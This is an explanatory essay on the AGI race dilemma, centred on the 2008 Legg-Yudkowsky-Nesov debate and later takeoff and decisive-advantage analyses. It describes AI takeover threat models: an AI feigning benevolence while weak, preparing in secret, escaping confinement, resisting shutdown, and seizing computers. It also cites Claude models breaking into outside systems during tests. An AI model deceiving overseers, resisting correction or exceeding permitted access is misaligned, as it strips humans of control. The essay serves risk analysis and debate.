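# Whether a Safety-Focused Team Should Try to Make the First Powerful AGI Safe When Others May Launch an Unsafe One First

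## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build one, and some researchers believe that a badly built one could kill everyone on Earth. If a team that shares this fear spends years making its own AGI safe, a less careful team may finish first and launch a system that nobody controls. But if the careful team hurries to stay ahead, it may launch such a system itself.

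A team that is less careful about safety has an easier job. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned of an arms race that might go to "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) likewise asked planners to allow for many projects that cannot or will not commit the resources that a solid solution needs. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had already raised the dilemma in 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He objected that a team which solves safety before it builds anything will probably not be first.

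Nobody was close to building AGI in 2008, but by December 2026 the question has become a practical one for the leading companies. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in November 2026, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. Developers' ability to control AI has not kept up with what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers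 favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

### AGI, Friendly AI and unsafe AGI

People disagree so much about what AGI means that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid the term in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as Kraus (2025) notes in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They write instead about superintelligence, a system that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. For a team with rivals, the system that matters is the first powerful AGI, meaning the first AGI able to change the world's course by itself or in its owners' hands, whoever builds it.

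Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AGI whose designers know its goals are good for humanity because they built it to have such goals. The capital letter distinguishes the technical sense from the everyday one. An earlier, slightly different definition was based on behaviour. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) required any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans to act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them, however advanced it later becomes. This excluded any safety method that relies on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such a method fails once the machine improves.

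By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues emphasized an AI's motives, which had to be benevolent and stay benevolent while the AI rewrote its own code. They used the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Nobody could inspect Deep Blue and conclude that it would win, but an inspection might reveal that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, a designer might guarantee what an AGI is trying to do without guaranteeing what it will achieve. They illustrated the stability of motives with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to die. An AGI with good goals would have the same kind of reason to keep them. On this view, the designer's task is to select a mind that prefers to be Friendly, not to add a conscience module to some other mind.

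An unsafe AGI is a powerful AGI whose makers do not control its goals or behaviour, so that launching it could kill everyone. It need not be malicious. The term also covers an AGI that happens to turn out well, if its makers had no good reason to expect that. Friendly AI sets a very high standard of safety. A team might settle for less, such as a system that behaved well in training and is closely monitored by other programs. How long the safety work takes depends a good deal on which standard the team aims for.

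These terms also help explain why carelessness is an advantage in a race. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), treats it as acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI. Cheaper computing makes this last result easier to reach because it lets people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but doesn't obviously help them make it Friendly.

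### Why an unsafe AGI might kill everyone

The argument begins with how engineers make present-day AI. They set up billions of numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts them until the model's output scores well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished weights and work out how the model will behave in a new situation.

Two things can then go wrong with the AI's goals, according to *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Developers may choose a goal that leaves out much of what people value. An old example, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, is an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Or developers may choose a sensible goal and fail to get it into the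 system. MIRI considers this the more basic problem and compares it to evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced people who crave sugar and fat, and those cravings were a fair guide to nutrition only before junk food existed. Training may similarly give an AI a substitute goal that matches the developers' intention in the laboratory but not elsewhere.

A wrong goal does little harm in a weak system, but the next step of the argument is that the system gains power. Having a goal here means only that the AI keeps steering towards a result, as a chess program does whatever its opponent plays. A system can reach almost any result more easily if it goes on running, keeps its present goal and controls more resources. Attempts to switch it off or correct it are therefore obstacles, and so are people who need the same energy and matter. As Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 chapter,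 "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

Whether the machine would win such a conflict depends on how far its thinking surpasses ours. Yudkowsky pointed out that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and that physics permits a brain a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. MIRI takes as its minimum a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, or roughly two centuries of work a week, though it concedes that experiments would slow the scientists down. An AI that can do AI research could also improve its successors, which would then improve theirs, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

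This danger differs from that of other technologies because there is no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, and they can do so with any AI too weak to overpower them. But the methods they learn must then work on an AI strong enough to overpower them, when a failure would leave nobody to correct it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to trusting a spacecraft near Mars after testing it only on Earth. Good test results may also mislead. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence while it is weak, since being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goals. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows that people might get a warning if an AI with perhaps a 10% chance of taking over tried anyway because it expected stronger AIs to come later. People would still have to deal with those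 stronger AIs under new conditions.

If all these steps hold, staying out of the race protects no one. A cautious project can stop when it sees danger, but MIRI points out that this does not stop incautious ones, and an AGI that consumes the resources humans need to survive would also kill the people who had argued against building it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

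Many researchers reject this premise. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but dismisses the prediction that it may wipe out humanity within five years (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom (*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, 2026).

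Kraus examines the argument in more detail and finds it unproven at each step. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes, so the comparison with sugar and fat may make alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) look harder than it is. Kraus also distinguishes intelligence from power. Laboratories can guard their weights better, cheap models can monitor stronger ones, and a rogue system might face billions of other capable AI agents. Kraus's most telling point, about the second try, is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone, without making clear why. If ability grows gradually, each generation can help make the next one safe.

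In the book's cautionary story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, and it goes on to conquer the world. Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis, and no conquest has followed. This is a small piece of evidence against placing the point of no return at that level of ability, though we can infer little from it about stronger systems.

The dilemma does not depend on MIRI's 90% estimate of extinction risk. Even at 10%, a team would have strong reasons to care who launches first and how safe the system is. On LeCun's view the dilemma disappears, and a team that comes second loses customers and influence, as in any other industry. The technical premise behind the worry, that alignment is unsolved, also has support outside MIRI's circle. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brought together forecasters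 who expect an explosive advance and scholars who expect a slow one, and both groups accept this premise.

### Whose cooperation a plan needs

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A plan needs unanimous cooperation if one defector or a small group can defeat it catastrophically. Halting a technology usually requires this, since a single laboratory that carries on can undo the halt, and Yudkowsky called such plans unworkable. A majoritarian strategy, such as slowing a dangerous technology, needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations, to act in a particular way. Yudkowsky thought that this sometimes works, given decades of effort and some luck. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task, as when a group speeds up a technology it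 considers desirable. He judged local strategies generally the most plausible, because $100 million is hard to raise but vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

Whether a majoritarian strategy can work for AGI depends on the technology. If no single AGI can do catastrophic damage, and a majority of Friendly ones can protect humanity from a few that are not, then laws that make researchers report their safety methods, or penalise them for harm, might be enough, even though some teams would still make mistakes. If one defector's AGI can destroy the world, a majority is not enough. Yudkowsky compared this to the speed of light, because people have to find out which case they are in and cannot choose it. In 2008 he planned for a case in which the first AGI past some threshold settles the outcome, so one team has to get Friendly AI right once, before anyone else builds to a lower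 standard. MIRI has since come to demand an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence, which is at the difficult end of the 2008 scale.

### What a careful team can do

A team that takes the danger seriously and has rivals can choose among four courses.

| Course | Whose cooperation it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the safety work, then build | Nobody's outside the team | A rival launches an unsafe AGI in the meantime |
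| Build fast with the safety the team already has | Nobody's outside the team | The team's own AGI is unsafe, or its speed pushes rivals to cut corners |
| Help whoever is ahead to make its AGI safe | The leading team's | The leader declines the help, or the help is too little or too late |
| Get everyone to slow down | That of most developers and the governments over them | Some developers carry on and take the lead |

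A team can combine some of these. A slowdown would give a patient team the years it needs, and a company can build quickly while it lobbies for rules that bind its competitors too. Other combinations conflict, because researchers working on capability are not working on safety, and a team that stops building may lose its influence over those that continue. The 2008 argument was mostly about whether a team with faster rivals could risk waiting to build until it had finished the safety work.

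## The 2008 argument between Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky published an autobiographical post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 September 2008. He had drawn up plans for an AGI in 1997. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but still had not stopped, partly, he thought, because AGI researchers lose standing with their colleagues if they admit that they are not ready to write code. When he looked back at the 1997 plans in late 2002, he concluded that if they described anything that could run, running it would have destroyed the world. After 2002 he adopted the rule of a person crossing a minefield, who steps only on ground they know is safe.

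Yudkowsky then extended the lesson to other people who were trying to build AGI. He wrote that they can easily imagine a newspaper headline about a rival's success, and those with companies know that the money can run out, but a mistake of their own that kills six billion people isn't real to them in the same way. So when they hear about Friendly AI, they answer that a project that delays for safety will lose to projects that don't care about safety. Yudkowsky admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and that he used to give this answer himself. He stopped when he realized that the best available project might still not be good enough. He compared the problem to an exam with a fixed pass mark, where doing better than the other candidates isn't enough to pass.

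This may explain why AGI builders like the argument about rivals, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. A careless project can finish first even if the person warning about it is mainly worried about headlines. Yudkowsky partly conceded this in the comments when he wrote that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that a claim isn't false just because foolish people make it.

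### Legg's objection and the first replies

Legg began by restating Yudkowsky's plan as first working out an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem, and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because people who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that waited for it would be unlikely to be first.

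Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the team knows the result will be good. A team that will launch only an AGI it knows to be Friendly cannot save time by leaving out Friendliness, because it would then have nothing it was willing to launch. Nesov accepted part of Legg's point about concrete designs. He agreed that thinking about how to build an AGI might produce an insight into Friendliness, much as studying statistics or neuroscience might. But he wanted people to do this only as study, without actually trying to build anything, and he thought even that was dangerous.

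Yudkowsky rejected the division into two steps. He saw Friendly AI research as AGI research that rules out a large class of designs as unstable. He said that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He also said that he had already worked out a handful of basic problems, and that other AGI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those, although ignoring them looked certain to be fatal.

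Yudkowsky also advised Legg to think of the problem as a sheer blank wall, which gets no lower when a team is short of time. He argued that in practice a researcher who watches the competition stops seeing what the problem requires, even if in theory it is possible to watch both. When Legg said that Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first, Yudkowsky answered, "Who are you trying to negotiate with?"

That is sensible advice for someone working on a hard problem, since a person who knows there are only two years left will be tempted to look for a version that can be solved in two years. It is less clear that the advice applies to the team's director, who has to decide which research to fund, whether to talk to competitors and when to launch. Some of these decisions depend on how far along the competitors are.

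### "The first powerful AGI"

Legg answered that none of this changed his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many around the world, and that it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. It would probably lose, and its work would then be unlikely to affect humanity's future. A commenter called pdf23ds completed Legg's sentence with "then we're all doomed".

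Nesov had said that beating other teams matters only if one can offer something better than they can. Legg thought this "might not be all that hard". Most of the AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He thought a machine built by people like that would almost certainly kill everyone, and he preferred one that would "only probably kill us". He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was likely to be the one that mattered. Provably safe designs on paper would be of little use if an unsafe AGI had already killed everyone.

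In a long reply, Nesov conceded that if a team *knows* its plan has some chance of success, say above 1%, then it has a design for a Friendly AI, though maybe not a very good one, and should launch it if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely. He would accept any plan that met this test, and gave superintelligent clusters of lobsters as an example. But he denied that a team could reach even 1% by taking precautions with an AGI it did not understand, which he compared to guessing a lottery number or the missing part of a long key.

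He gave two reasons for thinking the target was so small. Human morality is complicated, and nothing so complicated will appear in an AI's goals by accident. The AI must also keep its goals through trillions of steps, since a system that slowly drifts away from a good goal is useless. If the designers leave something out, they will have to confine the AI, and a tiny flaw in the confinement will let it escape. He also doubted that many teams would ever have a plan with a known 1% chance of success. A team that understood its design well enough to justify that number could probably go on to become almost certain of success.

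Nesov and Legg disagree less here than their tone suggests. In the emergency Nesov describes, the team has a 1% chance of a good outcome if it launches and a 0.1% chance if it does not, so he says it should launch. Legg would say the same. Both choose the better odds, but they disagree on the factual question of how much a hurried team can improve those odds by being careful.

### Yudkowsky's limit on reckless rivals

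If careless teams were faster, Yudkowsky needed a reason to think they would not win. The commenter Yvain, who had asked how much Friendliness research is enough before a team should build, wrote that Yudkowsky must have a lot of contempt for his competitors, since any who were his intellectual equals would beat him by going at full speed.

Yudkowsky answered from his own history that there is a limit to how clever a person can be while still making this mistake. He thought that in 2000 he was about as smart and well informed as a person can be while still charging ahead with an AGI that ignores the problem. He took himself in 2002 as the limit for someone who tries to make an AGI Friendly but works to a low standard. He was clever enough to be dangerous at both times, but neither state lasted. When he finished a long paper on the design of general intelligence in 2002, he was less than four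 months from giving up that way of working. He expected people below these limits to keep taking the quick and imprecise path and waste a great deal of time on it, and people who rise above them to see the danger and stop.

He did not find this very comforting, because someone with a different kind of mind might get further than he had without seeing the problem, though he knew of no such case. He called the situation "not good" and said everything depended on one last hope, that no sufficiently able person would stay reckless for long.

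Another commenter, Pete, had a more optimistic version of the same idea, that nobody smart enough to make an AI would be dumb enough to make one that fills the world with paperclips. Nick Tarleton replied that it could happen by accident.

About four years later, a commenter called William_Quixote made the better objection that intelligent people can have different values, and some are more willing than others to risk strangers' lives. The commenter's example was oil executives, who seem very good at getting what they want and unusually ready to impose large risks on third parties. A clever person with good values may also work for an institution that pushes them to serve its values instead. William_Quixote recalled a story, without a source, that some physicists on the Manhattan Project continued their work even though they were not certain that the bomb's reaction would ever stop. Those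 physicists were presumably above Yudkowsky's upper bound.

Events since 2008 favour this objection. LeCun's lack of concern about extinction suggests that great ability does not reliably lead people to see the danger. Seeing the danger does not make them stop, either. Most of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reported wanted the most advanced work slowed or stopped, but it continues. Legg himself is an awkward case for Yudkowsky, because he took the danger seriously in 2008, argued against waiting for a full solution anyway, and went on to co-found DeepMind.

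Yudkowsky's claim is also hard to reconcile with the warning in his 2008 chapter about people building AI by brute force. If they can do that, a team needs less insight as computers improve, and could eventually build an AGI with much less insight than he thought would let it see the danger.

### Legg's retort and his last request

Legg had meanwhile lost patience with talk of what Nature does and does not care about. He accused Nesov of repeating slogans and replied with one of his own, that Nature doesn't care how committed a team is to Friendly AI theory, and if somebody else launches the first AGI, "it kills you just the same". This turns Yudkowsky's exam analogy against him, since a candidate who hands in a perfect paper too late also fails.

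Nesov agreed, but said that this was no reason to put hope in a lost cause. He thought Friendly AI research was still the better bet, partly because AGI was a nearly dead field and there were not 50,000 teams with any clue how to proceed. He also considered what would happen if a careful team approached the likely winner. If the winner accepted that the danger was real and let the team work on Friendliness, the project would become a Friendly AI project and leave the race. If the team got only a month with the design and still had no workable plan, it would not have made anything safer.

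Legg then repeated his summary and asked Nesov for a concrete example in which one would not want to work to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov answered that safety is a very small target. He saw nothing wrong with "working on safety" if it meant halting the launch and developing a Friendly AI from the existing design, which he said would be the only way to survive. But he argued that tinkering that stops short of a full solution does not improve the odds at all, and that a team has a better chance of winning the race in the first place. Legg did not respond.

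Nesov's answer does not provide the requested counterexample. His closest example is the month of fruitless work on somebody else's AGI, but that work is useless rather than harmful, and a team with nothing better to do that month would lose nothing by trying. Nesov's main objection is that the team does have something better to do, which is to build a Friendly AI before anyone else builds an AGI. But that is also a way to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Because Legg's summary states an aim that Yudkowsky and Nesov shared, it is hard to find a counterexample to it, and it does not help a team decide what to do.

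### The two arguments, premise by premise

Legg never set his argument out in full, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. Many teams are working on AI, and most AI researchers dismiss the safety problem.
2. Solving Friendliness takes longer than building the first powerful AGI.
3. So a small team that solves Friendliness before it builds will probably not be first.
4. The first powerful AGI will probably decide what happens to everyone.
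5. So a perfectly safe design that arrives second will probably save nobody.
6. A first AGI whose makers took some care is less likely to kill everyone than one whose makers took none.
7. A careful team can increase the care that goes into the first AGI, by building it or by influencing whoever does.
8. So the team should make the first powerful AGI as safe as it can, and not hold out for a complete solution.

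The reply, combining what Yudkowsky and Nesov wrote, goes like this:

1. The first powerful AGI will probably decide what happens to everyone.
2. Very few possible designs are safe, and a near miss kills everyone just as a wild miss does.
3. A team can hit so small a target only if it understands why its design is safe, and it cannot gain that understanding at the last minute.
4. So partial care hardly improves the odds, and a team gains nothing by launching a partly safe AGI first.
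5. A team that keeps its eye on its rivals will talk itself into a lower standard.
6. Most reckless teams are not able to build an AGI, and people who become able to do so mostly come to see the danger.
7. So the team should ignore its rivals, work on the full solution and launch only what it knows to be Friendly.

Legg's first five steps show that waiting will probably fail. To show that hurrying will succeed, he also needs the claims that partial care helps and that the team can apply it where it matters. Yudkowsky's reply has a similar gap, because it argues against hurrying without showing that waiting will succeed. If partial care is worthless, a team has no reason to hurry even when it is sure to lose the race. His claim about reckless rivals adds only that the team might not lose.

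### Where they part

The deepest disagreement was about whether partial safety helps. Yudkowsky and Nesov thought safety work was worthless until it was nearly complete, while Legg thought each piece of work lowered the chance of disaster somewhat. Yudkowsky's standard was very high, but when Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could be 100% certain that a design was safe, he said he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness means for the AI, a mathematical proof that the AI has this property when it starts if its transistors work properly, and a formal account of what it will try to prove before it changes itself. He could imagine attempting this and surviving, "but not anything short of that".

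Around 2010 the commenter timtyler objected that the future probably holds a range of outcomes, some better than others, and that a pass-or-fail mentality could do serious damage "if the exam isn't being graded that way". No AGI existed that could settle the question. Nesov's confidence about the size of the target is a little surprising, since he also said there was no meaningful science of AGI yet.

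They also disagreed about who was likely to build AGI first. Legg based his view on the number of teams and the restrictions Yudkowsky had placed on his own. Yudkowsky thought carelessness would eventually slow a team down. A later commenter, homunq, argued that if AI improves in small steps, its builders will need a lot of research just to keep each version stable, so the unsafe route may not be much easier than the safe one. But homunq did not think this supported Yudkowsky's caution, because researchers who move in small steps will make many small mistakes before they are able to make a fatal one.

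Finally, unless a team expects to build the first AGI itself, Legg's position requires that it can do something about an AGI built by others. He did not explain how in 2008, though in 2009 he proposed a way of funding AGI teams. The commenter Kingreaper suggested around 2010 that if Yudkowsky finished his safety theory while somebody else was finishing an AGI, the two might be able to partly combine their results. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that Friendliness is not a module. Another late commenter, VAuroch, argued that a solution robust enough to satisfy Yudkowsky would have to work all the way down to the hardware, and would therefore already be an AGI.

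One of the rivals, Ben Goertzel, was working with his team on an AGI design called OpenCogPrime. He wrote in the thread that if a practical project made the big breakthrough, it would be very good to have people like Yudkowsky around to help guide the next steps. So at least one competitor was willing to listen, though he was offering to do so after the breakthrough, when Nesov thought it would probably be too late.

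### What both sides accepted

Legg, Yudkowsky and Nesov all thought that an AGI could kill everyone, that most people in the field were not taking this seriously, and that a careless team might build one before a careful team did. They also agreed that intelligence alone would not make an AGI safe, and that somebody would have to work on safety. None of them suggested asking governments to slow the careless teams down.

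Above all, they assumed that the first powerful AGI would probably decide the outcome. Pete, one of the few commenters who disagreed, argued that even the first strong AI would not be able to destroy the world. Doug_S. replied that the worry is about the first AI capable of recursive self-improvement, not the first AI as such. If Doug_S. is wrong and no single AGI decides the outcome, the straightforward answer to Legg's request is that a team might do more good by working on later AGIs, or on the laws and defences that would contain a bad one.

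## Why the first powerful AGI might decide the outcome

Nobody in the 2008 thread argued at length for the assumption that the first powerful AGI would decide what happens to everyone. Yudkowsky had defended it in his chapter on global risk, and in November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson began a long public debate with him about it. Whether the assumption holds depends on how far ahead the leading project is, how fast its AI improves, and how easily others can copy its work.

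### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passes some key threshold of intelligence. This assumes that an unfriendly AI that passes the threshold first can wipe out humanity, and that a Friendly one can stop a hostile AI from appearing later, or at least from doing harm. Yudkowsky cites humans as a precedent. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but humans ended up with all the technology because they passed such a threshold a little earlier.

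He had several possible thresholds in mind, and they require very different leads over rivals. One is the point at which self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, like a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. An AI past this point might become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, before any rival reached that point.

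Another threshold is control of very fast physical tools. At a million times human speed, an AI would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Yudkowsky imagined it using the time to design proteins, order them from commercial laboratories, and assemble them into molecular machines that build further machines. A lead of a few hours might be enough to decide the outcome, because the first AI with such machines could disable a rival's laboratory before the rival finished building its own machines.

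His last threshold is acquiring a resource that only one AI can hold. For example, an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely any of this was, though he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable case. He also saw reason to plan for them even if he was wrong, because a team that prepares for one decisive AI can change its plans if AIs turn out to grow slowly, but a team that relies on slow growth fails catastrophically if there is a sudden jump. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that the possibility is real. Working on one perfect AI also takes time away from the laws and defences that a world with many AIs would need.

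### From a small lead to control

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the name decisive strategic advantage to a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's route from a small lead to control goes roughly like this:

1. Several projects are trying to build AGI, and one of them is some months ahead.
2. The leader's system becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and no rival has such a system yet.
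3. The gap widens, because the leader now has fast AI researchers and its rivals still depend on people.
4. The system becomes much better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money.
5. It prepares in secret for as long as people could still stop it.
6. It acts openly once nobody can resist, and prevents anyone from building a competitor.

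Bostrom thought that the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, strongly affects whether more than one project goes through it at the same time. Two projects are unlikely to overlap if takeoff lasts days, but several probably will if it lasts decades. He thought a takeoff lasting months or years could involve one project or several at once.

A project with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom replied that human leaders hold back for reasons that may not apply to an AI. They are unsure of winning, need other people to obey them, and value controlling a second continent less than controlling the first. Atomic bombs also could not design better bombs, so the American lead did not grow by itself.

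### Hanson's case against a single winner

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.) Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors whom a company called UberTool approaches with a plan. UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It will keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and come out only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

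Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at improving computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. They understood what was coming long before almost anyone else and were using their own tools, but they did not take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that an effective tool usually also needs thousands of small insights beyond a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

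Hanson then argued that a leader pulls further ahead if past wins help it win again, or if success depends on a few crucial choices. Its lead shrinks if competitors can see what it is doing, share technical standards, or buy from each other, since a winner's suppliers gain too. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread to many groups. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaks, and expected them to matter in future too.

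Yudkowsky accepted the list but added what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

One way to understand Yudkowsky's point is that however good Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, became, people still had to come up with the next idea, and the tools didn't make them much cleverer. An AI that does research removes at least part of this limit. Hanson's point about small insights still holds, because an AI may need thousands of experiments to find them, and experiments take time and computing power.

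### Why a slow takeoff might still produce one winner

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 LessWrong post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one group could get far ahead even if takeoff takes years. When technology advances faster, the same lead in time is a larger lead in technology.

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and AI makes research ten times faster once a company reaches level 3. The table measures levels in months of work at the old pace. The leader reaches level 3 at month 0.

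| Month | Leader's level | Runner-up's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 63 | 33 | 30 |

The runner-up is three months behind throughout, but by the time it speeds up, the leader is thirty months of progress ahead, measured at the old pace. This gap equals the lead in time multiplied by the pace of progress, so it stays the same while the pace is constant and grows if the pace increases again. At a hundred times the old pace, a three-month lead equals 25 years of progress at the old pace.

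The example assumes that AI multiplies progress by ten, which is harder than multiplying the number of researchers by ten. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With this formula, ten times the labour and the same computing power gives only about 3.5 times the progress. To get ten times the progress from labour alone, a company would need about 66 times the labour.

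The example also assumes that the runner-up learns nothing from the leader. If it can copy the leader's methods after a month, its lag falls towards one month and the gap shrinks too. So the argument about slow takeoff shows that a short lead could be enough if the leader can keep its discoveries secret, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about leaks.

### One powerful AI or many

A thirty-month lead is decisive only if the leader can use it before the others are ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They assume that at least one AGI will seek power, and ask how likely it is that a single one prevails.

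In their model the first AGI wants to disable all its potential competitors, and the second wants to protect itself. Let A be the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, D the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and L the second's lag behind the first. A single AGI prevails if

A < L + D.

The length of takeoff does not appear in the inequality because the model assumes it is the same for both AGIs. Takeoff can still matter by changing the other quantities, so the model need not contradict Bostrom. In the example above, an attack that needs twenty months of research at the old pace needs only two at the new one, which is less than the three-month lag. Faster research can therefore make a previously harmless lead decisive.

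Two of the paper's numerical cases show how much depends on the lag. If L averages 60 days, A averages 6 and D averages 3, a single winner is almost certain. If L averages 15 days, A averages 30 and D averages 3, the chance of one is about 0.3%. (The unit is arbitrary and could be weeks instead.) The authors lean towards expecting a single winner. They expect attack to be easier than defence in computer security when neither side has invested much, because an attacker needs only one hole and the defender has to find that same one. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all the holes, which could reverse the advantage.

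They would prefer many AGIs to one. If each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance, while a large population would include some friendly ones. They admit that people might also be killed in a long war among the AGIs. The preference depends on the friendly tenth being able to protect us, but the model shows only when a second AGI can defend itself. An AGI that survives by hiding, or by making a deal with the first, would count as a successful defence but would do nothing for people.

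### AI that speeds up AI research

Engelbart's tools did not speed up his team enough to matter, but AI now seems to be speeding up the companies that build it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes AI systems as automating more of the work of building themselves.

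METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

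A doubling would make a three-month lead worth six months of progress at the earlier pace, not thirty. Even the doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

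Others accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI is the main cause. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once these computers are counted. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, compares companies and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same change of method had reached it later. If so, the industry has had one large improvement that spread between companies, and AI is not yet speeding up its own development in a self-reinforcing way.

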